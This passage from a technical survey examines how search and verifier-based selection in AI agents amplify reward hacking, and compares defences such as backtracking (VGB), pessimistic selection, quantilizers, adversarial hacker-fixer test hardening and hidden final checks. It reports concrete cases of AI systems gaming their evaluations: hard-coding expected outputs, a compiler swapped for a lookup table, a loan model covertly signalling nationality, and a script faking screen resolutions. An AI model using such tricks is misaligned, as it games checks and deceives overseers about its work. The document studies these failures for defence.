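Ordinary training therefore teaches the model to write trivial tests. MONA, the method that Farquhar and colleagues propose, trains each step only on its own reward, so the model gains nothing in the first step from making the second one easier. In the experiment, both methods used the same step rewards. Ordinary training raised the measured reward, but the programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better.

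This experiment separates the effect of training from the effect of task length more cleanly than the benchmarks do, because every run had two steps and no selection among candidates. The set-up was artificial in that the researchers told the model it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, so that training had something to improve.

In a toy grid world, an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes in and score twice. Agents learned this trick only when they were trained to optimize over more than a few future steps. The number of future steps whose rewards could influence an action grew, while the length of the task stayed the same.

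MONA needs someone to judge whether a step is likely to be useful later, and its success depends heavily on the source of that judgement. In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan. Ordinary training taught it to covertly signal the nationality through the tone of its summary. When Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and checking the result, the hidden signals came back, because the frozen copy responded to them too.

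That score is almost the same as the action value, or chance of success, that a perfect inner verifier would report. Such a verifier therefore doesn't protect against a flawed final check. If trivial tests make a pass more likely, it will correctly give them a high score, and a more accurate critic will favour them more reliably. Zainullina and colleagues trained their critic on the outcomes of finished runs, so it could learn such preferences wherever the tests had gaps. Bhandari and colleagues asked their verifier to judge whether a command is sensible work, which is closer to the approval that MONA uses. That kind of verifier can still approve a bad step that looks good, and MONA doesn't prevent exploits that need only one step, such as writing a program that hard-codes the expected outputs.

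### Search over whole programs

Selection matters much more when a system evolves whole programs against an automatic evaluator. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites some of the best-scoring programs so far, an evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the next round starts from the best of these. A search can go through thousands of versions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports using AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and finding improved solutions to several.

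They also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search found loopholes in the evaluator. Some arose because the evaluator tested only finitely many points when a condition had to hold at infinitely many. For example, if a function must be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks it only at certain points, the search can find one that is negative between them. Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians on the project, wrote in a blog post, *math discovery at scale*, that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in their verification code. In his examples, it found degenerate solutions or took advantage of scoring that was too forgiving of approximate ones.

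Sakana AI had a similar experience in February 2025 with a system that evolved code for graphics processors. Outside analysts could not reproduce the speed-ups the company had announced. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company said that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

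Neither account reports how fast exploitation grows with the number of rounds. They do show that heavy selection can find exploits without further training of the model, since even a rare exploit is likely to appear among thousands of rewrites. The loop can then compound the problem, because the model's next rewrite starts from the high-scoring exploit. In the formula, p rises during the search even though the model's weights stay the same.

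SpecBench describes a case in which selection clearly caused the harm. An agent using OpenAI's Codex had to write a C compiler, and a tree search kept the versions that passed the most visible tests. An early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version was a 2,900-line table that matched each visible test program to a stored output, and it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The generator had to produce the table before the search could select it, but it had also produced the real compiler, which the search discarded because its visible score was lower.

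That case isn't typical of the benchmark. With Claude Code, the average gap was about 43 to 48 points under all three search methods that Zhao and colleagues tried. One of those methods revises a single program and returns the last version, without choosing among candidates, so most of Claude Code's gap must have come from the generator and the tests. Selection mattered more for Codex, whose gap was largest when the search kept the best-scoring version so far, but OpenCode's gap was largest under tree search.

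An earlier study by the same team, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), examined the problem over a longer search. Agents tried to speed up 43 pieces of graphics-processor code, guided by how fast each piece ran alone. The researchers then measured whether the changes also sped up the training of a full model. After 10 steps, the share of tasks that ran faster alone was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share that sped up full training. After 100 steps, the gap was 57.8 points. The study describes this growth as compounding.

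The figures alone don't establish that a given speed-up is less likely to be real after a longer search. A task can only count as exploited once it has a visible speed-up, and longer searches find one on more tasks. Suppose two thirds of visible speed-ups are empty, however long the search runs. If the share of tasks with a visible speed-up grows from 40% to 87%, the reported difference grows from about 27 to 58 percentage points, although the chance that any given speed-up is real hasn't changed. Each extra step also gave the search another candidate to choose from, so the number of steps and the amount of selection rose together. The result does show that a long search can leave a user with many more empty speed-ups than a short one.

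More optimization can also reduce exploitation if it uses a different score. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, ran a search that rewrote a research agent's code. Each version of the agent could see one set of scores while working on its tasks, but the search accepted a rewrite only if it improved results on hidden data. Over eight days, the search tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

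The researchers then tested the agents on graphics-processor tasks that had played no part in the selection. The reward hacking rate was 55% for the original agent, 32% for the selected agent, and 39% for an agent that engineers had developed over two years. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the improvement came from the code around it, such as how the agent searches and what it keeps in memory. Selection probably favoured versions that hacked less because inflating the visible scores does nothing to raise the hidden ones. The size of the fall is uncertain because this was a single run, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that more rounds of selection always bring more exploitation.

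Turn-level best-of-n differs from both kinds of search. AlphaEvolve selects directly on the evaluator's score, so it rewards candidates that exploit the evaluator's flaws. Bhandari and colleagues' inner verifier did not have the tests that graded the work, so favouring candidates it overrated would lead to reward hacking only when those candidates also happened to exploit a flaw in those tests. That may be why their audit found no rise in reward hacking with more candidates.

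## Which designs keep small errors from building up?

A verifier's error does lasting damage only if the verifier overrates a bad command, the search favors high scores strongly enough to pick that command, nothing undoes it later, and the result passes the final check. A remedy can target any of these conditions. Researchers have tested backtracking and gentler selection mainly on generated text. They have studied making verifiers harder to fool and keeping the final check separate in agent tasks, but mostly for the tests that grade finished work rather than the verifier used to choose each command.

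### Going back on a choice

Rohatgi and colleagues designed an algorithm, VGB, that can take back a step. It treats all possible partial outputs as a tree. The parent of a partial output is the same text without its last step, and its children are the texts that are one step longer. The program starts from an empty text and repeats this move:

```
with probability 1/2, stay at the current text
otherwise move to a neighbour, with odds given by these weights:
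    each child:  generator's probability of that step × verifier's value of the child
    the parent:  verifier's value of the current text
```

Suppose the verifier gives the current text a value of 0.4, and the generator is equally likely to add either of two letters, which lead to values of 0.3 and 0.5. Multiplying each child's value by its probability gives weights of 0.15 and 0.25, which add up to 0.4. The parent's weight is the current text's value, also 0.4, so when the program moves, it goes back half the time. If the verifier had overrated the current text at 0.8, the program would have been more likely to move there, but the parent would then outweigh the children by two to one, and the program would go back two thirds of the time.

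These effects balance exactly in the long run. The relative frequency with which the program visits two finished outputs depends only on the generator's probability of writing each and on their final scores. Errors in the intermediate values affect only how much time the program spends on unfinished texts. In the letters example, where the verifier slightly overrated a, VGB would produce a and b equally often.

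The guarantee requires an exact score for finished outputs and intermediate estimates within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth. For an output of T steps, VGB then needs about T²·(1+ε)⁴ moves, ignoring constants and logarithms, to get as close to the target distribution as the user wants. The T² arises because the program goes forward and back about equally often, and a random walk needs about T² moves to cover a distance of T. The program may still be at an unfinished text after that many moves, so the basic version may have to run about T times, which takes about T³ moves in total. Making the program spend more time at finished outputs reduces the total to about T². For 50 steps, that is about 2,500 moves, compared with 50 for an ordinary run.

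Without an exact final score, VGB isn't guaranteed to reach the target distribution. For this case, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, that VGB rarely makes a typical good output far less likely than it should be. But with 50 steps and estimates within 10%, the bound still allows up to a tenth of the target's outputs to be more than 29,000 times less likely than they should be.

An agent's final score usually comes from a test suite, which can accept wrong work. VGB would then sample from the runs that pass, including the false positives, in the same proportions as the generator produces them. Its output could be at most as accurate as the output from retrying until the tests pass, which is still better than a search that favours the false positives.

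In the experiments, no setting of step-by-step best-of-n beat VGB on both accuracy and variety in the bracket-completion task. When a small Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths about 24% more closely than step-by-step sampling without backtracking, and did about as well on two other measures. VGB usually needed more computation. All these tasks generate text, which is easy to undo.

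An agent using VGB would have to restore its environment every time it went back a step. With a good verifier, about a quarter of VGB's 2,500 moves for a 50-turn task, or about 625, would go back. Dong and colleagues measured 14.2 seconds for restoring a state by replaying commands, so 625 restores would take about two and a half hours. With their fast snapshots, the restores would take just over a second in total, but the agent would still have to generate and run hundreds of extra commands. If the agent has sent an email, it can't return to the state before it did so. It can send a correction, but this adds a new step to a history that still contains the mistake, so VGB's guarantee no longer applies.

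### Selecting less hard

Best-of-n always picks the candidate with the highest score, so even a tiny preference can decide nearly every choice, as in the letters example. Several methods make selection depend on how much the scores differ, or reduce scores that are likely to be wrong.

Huang and colleagues propose inference-time pessimism, in which the program draws many candidates and sets a threshold partway up their range of scores. It then accepts a candidate that scores above the threshold with a probability proportional to the difference. The parameter β controls how high the threshold is. If scores run from 0 to 1, no candidate can become more than roughly 1/β times as likely as it was under the generator, however many candidates the program draws.

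This limit would fix the earlier example of a verifier that ranks every correct candidate above every wrong one, except for one overrated candidate in a thousand. Suppose half the candidates are correct and score 0.8, ordinary wrong ones score 0.2, and the overrated one scores 1. With β = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.6, and the method returns a correct answer 99.6% of the time, compared with only 37% for best-of-n with a thousand candidates. Pessimism is less effective against common errors. If one candidate in ten were overrated, it would return a wrong answer a third of the time, compared with 57% for best-of-eight.

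For a fixed β, the guaranteed quality doesn't fall as the number of candidates grows. With the best β, the guarantee is within a constant factor of the best any method can achieve. But the best β depends on how accurate the verifier is and how well the generator covers good answers, which a developer may not know.

In practice, the gains depended on the verifier. On GSM8K, best-of-n with the weak reward model OASST made Phi-3-Mini less accurate than no selection, while pessimism raised its accuracy by 0.9%. With the two largest reward models, best-of-n did slightly better than pessimism, and many of the other differences were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suggest that best-of-n may already be close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong.

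Yu and colleagues object that this method treats all unusual answers alike, including good ones. Their alternative, caution, estimates how unusual each answer is for the reward model. They train a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal activations. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike its training data, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the score and then apply best-of-n as usual. This roughly doubles the computation needed for scoring.

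| Selection among 512 answers | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The method in the last row ignores the reward model's score and picks the answer that looks most ordinary. It did best on the two harder sets, so using the reward model's score did more harm than good on those problems. The network was trained only on GSM8K problems, so the method carried over to other subjects to some extent.

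In an agent, caution could discourage commands the agent needs. A repair is often unusual because it responds to a fault that few earlier runs contained. If caution lowers the repair's score, the agent becomes less likely to recover. Caution also won't catch a mistake that the generator makes routinely.

A developer can also measure how strongly selection should favor high scores. Khalaf and colleagues use soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). A λ of zero ignores the scores, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Their tuning program, HedgeTune, increases λ until true quality no longer rises with score among the selected candidates. In tests with small reward models trained on noisy preferences, this kept quality at the peak it reached before stronger selection began to lower it. When a reward model was misleading throughout, the right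 setting was λ = 0.

The tuning needs true quality scores for a sample of candidates. A more expensive judge can provide these for a chatbot's answers. For an agent's commands, someone would have to return to the same state many times and let the generator finish the task each time. A setting that works at turn 3 may also be wrong by turn 30, after selection has led the agent to unfamiliar states. The experiments on pessimism, caution and HedgeTune each selected one response to one prompt, so they don't show how the methods behave over many turns.

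### A limit that multiplies

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper* (2015), is a more general way to limit selection. It is meant for cases where the score leaves out something people care about. The announcement's example is a program that tries to win money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the actions the base policy might take and picks at random from the top fraction q (the top eighth if q = 1/8).

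This makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as under the base policy. The expected harm from a choice is therefore at most 1/q times what the base policy would cause, even for kinds of harm nobody thought to measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, describes this as appealing because it can make a class of actions safe without anyone having to trust each action in it. But it also raises the questions of how to estimate the base policy's expected harm and how to decide how much risk to accept.

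Like a quantilizer with q = 1/8, best-of-eight makes no action more than eight times as likely as it was before selection. On average, best-of-eight picks a candidate at the 89th percentile of scores. A quantilizer with q = 2/9 reaches the same average percentile with a lower limit, making no action more than 4.5 times as likely.

If the program selects at every turn, both limits grow exponentially with the length of the run. Over T turns, best-of-n's limit becomes nᵀ and the quantilizer's becomes (1/q)ᵀ. To keep the quantilizer's limit at eight over a 50-turn run, the program could discard only the lowest-scoring 4% of commands at each turn.

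Quantilizing whole trajectories keeps errors from building up. The agent could finish 16 runs and keep one of the best two at random, which makes any trajectory at most eight times as likely as it would be without selection, whatever its length. In the bell-curve model, with 50 independent turns and errors as large as the differences in quality, picking from the top eighth of finished runs gains about 8 units of true quality. Discarding the worst 4% of commands at every turn stays within the same eightfold limit but gains only about 3 units. Without a limit on the whole run, picking from the top eighth of commands at every turn would gain about 58 units, so the limit removes most of the benefit. Finishing 16 runs also requires 16 copies of the environment.

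Google DeepMind's safety strategy, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), rejects quantilizers as an inefficient safeguard for this kind of reason. Quantilizers restrict all of an agent's planning, including the large part that does no harm. According to the strategy, the intuition behind such methods is that finding an exploit takes more optimization than doing the task properly. o3's two-call shortcut in Thaman's benchmark showed that this isn't always true.

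### Several runs and a vote

A search can also keep several trajectories and compare their answers, so that one bad choice doesn't decide the outcome. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, combine this with gentler selection. At each step of a solution, the generator proposes one continuation, and two models score it. One estimates the probability that the step is correct, and the other the probability that the solution will reach the right answer from there. The program accepts the step with probability

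```
(chance the step is correct × chance of reaching the right answer)^α
```

With α = 10, a step whose combined score is 0.9 has a 35% chance of acceptance, and a step at 0.5 has a 0.1% chance. If the program rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of them at random, weighted heavily toward higher scores. It writes five solutions independently this way and returns the most common answer.

The study compared this method with others on five sets of mathematics, science, logic and common-sense problems, using a generator with 1.5 billion parameters:

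| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no verifier | 47.9% | 587 |
| Vote among 25 attempts, no verifier | 56.2% | 14,778 |
| Vote among 25 attempts, weighted by verifier scores | 59.4% | 14,791 |
| Beam search, step scores only | 46.0% | 19,837 |
| Best beam search with a vote | 60.7% | 12,639 |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency (α = 10) | 63.1% | 15,179 |

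Beam search with step scores helped on MATH, which resembles the verifier's training data, but on the science questions it lowered accuracy to 44.8%, from 56.0% for a single attempt without a verifier. Step scores can reward steps that add nothing, and the second model is meant to detect when the solution isn't making progress.

Most of the improvement over that beam search comes from using both scores and adding a vote. When Fadeeva and colleagues gave beam search both scores, its average accuracy rose from 46.0% to 53.6%, and adding a vote raised it to 60.8%. Selecting less hard, by replacing beam search with independent solutions and random acceptance, added the last 2.3 points. On small samples of problems outside the verifier's training area, this gentler method also stayed fairly stable as its budget grew, while beam search got worse. But it used about 140 times as much computation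 as a single attempt, much of it to run the verifiers.

Voting works well against errors that differ between trajectories. If five independent solutions are each right 60% of the time, a majority is right 68% of the time. Voting doesn't help if a shared flaw leads all five to the same wrong answer. Fadeeva and colleagues tested robustness by adding random noise to the verifiers' scores, which mainly produces errors that differ between trajectories.

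They also tested only questions with short answers that a program can compare. Two agents rarely write identical programs or leave their machines in identical states, so an agent would need a verifier to choose among the finished runs. In the closest test of this, Kang and colleagues selected at every turn and then chose among three finished runs, and the combination helped their two larger generators.

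### Training the verifier on what the search finds

When a search finds work that the verifier overrates, developers can train the verifier on it. Zainullina and colleagues suggested this for their critic but did not test it. This training would also make the training data more like the states that the agent reaches when it uses selection.

The critic might have to be retrained often. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), on predicting the outcome of unfinished coding runs, found that learned critics can be sensitive to changes in the agent's policy or the software around it. Estimating values by finishing many runs from each state avoids a stale critic, but the paper describes this as impractical for long tasks. Each new critic also changes which commands the agent picks, which leads it to new states where the critic may again be wrong.

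More evidence supports hardening the tests that grade finished work. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) began *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* by auditing 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks. They told three leading models to pass each task's tests without doing the task, and didn't let them see the tests. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. One of these tasks was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. A model replaced the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the three required values.

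The audit measured what agents can do when told to cheat. In Bhandari and colleagues' experiment, where nobody told agents to cheat, under 1% of passing attempts involved reward hacking. Agents therefore seldom use many of the loopholes available to them, but a verifier that happened to score attempts that use them higher could make reward hacking more common.

To close the loopholes, Zhong and colleagues run three models in a loop. A hacker looks for a way to pass the tests without doing the task. A fixer changes the tests to block the exploit. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the program keeps the change only if the solver still passes. The hacker can read the tests, which helps it find exploits that other agents might discover only later. In one task, it found the slow reference program in memory and slowed it further, so that its own code appeared 93,862 times faster. None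 of 49 attempts without access to the tests found this exploit.

The defences were built with Gemini 3 Flash and then tested against stronger models. On KernelBench, a benchmark of graphics-processor code, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate at cheating fell from 76% to 0%, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 61% to 0%. The KernelBench tasks share one set of tests, so a fix for one protects them all. On 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which are more varied, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell only from 39% to 17%. Exploits devised by people were harder to block, and their success rate fell from 50% to 39%.

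The stricter tests also rejected more good work. On Terminal-Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, the fixer added a check on a statistical model's gradients that blocked faked results but also rejected solutions that added a legitimate extra term. Even so, if the mix of honest and cheating attempts stayed the same, the stricter tests would roughly double the odds that a passing run was honest.

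On KernelBench, the researchers replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution to save time. The fixer then blocked the standard way of submitting code, which the reference didn't use, so the final tests rejected every honest attempt. After the fixer saw the rejected work and made another round of repairs, the pass rate rose back above 90% and the exploits stayed blocked. Some loopholes can't be closed this way. One task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but tests in a Docker container can't distinguish this from ordinary deletion.

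A similar loop might harden an inner verifier. The hacker would look for useless commands that the verifier ranks first, and the solver would check that the verifier still picks good commands. Changing the verifier would be more difficult than changing a test, because a new instruction to a model such as Kimi-K3 can affect its choices in tasks unrelated to the exploit.

### A final check that the search cannot see

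If the inner verifier also decides whether the finished work is acceptable, it will approve the mistakes it selected. A separate final check can catch them, but only if it has different weaknesses. Suppose the inner verifier accepts 20% of wrong work and the final check accepts 5%. If their errors are unrelated, the final check catches 95% of the wrong work that gets past the inner verifier. If the inner verifier also accepts all the wrong work that the final check accepts, the final check catches only 75%. Selection makes this worse by raising the share of wrong work with features that both overrate.

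Some kinds of separation between an agent and its tests are easy to build. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep extending their own code, the tests for each step run in a separate container on a copy of the agent's work, so the agent can't tamper with them while they run. Most of the tests also recheck behaviour from earlier steps, so an agent generally can't break an earlier step and still pass the new one. This limits how long an error can go unnoticed, if a later test covers it.

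Zhao and colleagues add another kind of separation by using hidden tests whose results the search never uses. These tests revealed that the C compiler was really a table of stored outputs. If a developer repeatedly picks the run with the best hidden score, the hidden tests become part of the search and this protection is lost. The developer would then need new tests to measure how good the chosen run really is.

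Independence is harder to get from a second language model. Zhong and colleagues argue that models of the same generation, trained on similar data, tend to find the same exploits. This helps a hacker model, which should find what the agent would try, but it means a final judge may miss the same faults as the inner verifier. In the data-merging run, the agent's own test used the same wrong labels and didn't catch them, but the benchmark's tests did.

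*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, argues that this problem has no permanent solution, because every verifier is a proxy for what the user wants. A good verifier must be practical to use at scale, reflect most of what the user wants, and stay reliable when a model is optimized against it. In the team's view, existing methods usually meet two of these requirements. Tests are practical at scale and fairly robust but cover little of the user's intent. Model judges cover more but are easier to exploit, and expert review is too slow. The team concludes that developers have to keep improving the verifier as the generator improves.

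Its main experiment trained coding agents with the usual tests plus a judge that removed tasks whose tests didn't match their instructions and a monitor that checked each run for shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix. Tests that check only the finished code can't detect such shortcuts. In one analysis, training runs that retrieved parts of the solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. With both additions, the share of tasks that agents solved by hacking fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share they solved without hacking rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. If both are shares of all attempts, the total pass rate fell from 69% to 61% even though the agents got much better at the real task.

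In the paper, the team calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of sustained optimization, which is a stronger claim than these results support. Their argument is mainly about training, which optimizes against a verifier more strongly than a choice among eight commands does. They also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide every question about what other programs do. But the theorem allows proofs about particular programs, and a proof checker can verify those reliably, though someone must still judge whether the proved property is the one the user needed.

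When two verifiers may miss the same errors, their agreement is poor evidence of how often both are wrong. People can estimate that rate by reviewing a random sample of the runs that passed. If both verifiers missed an error in 3% of those runs, a sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one such run.
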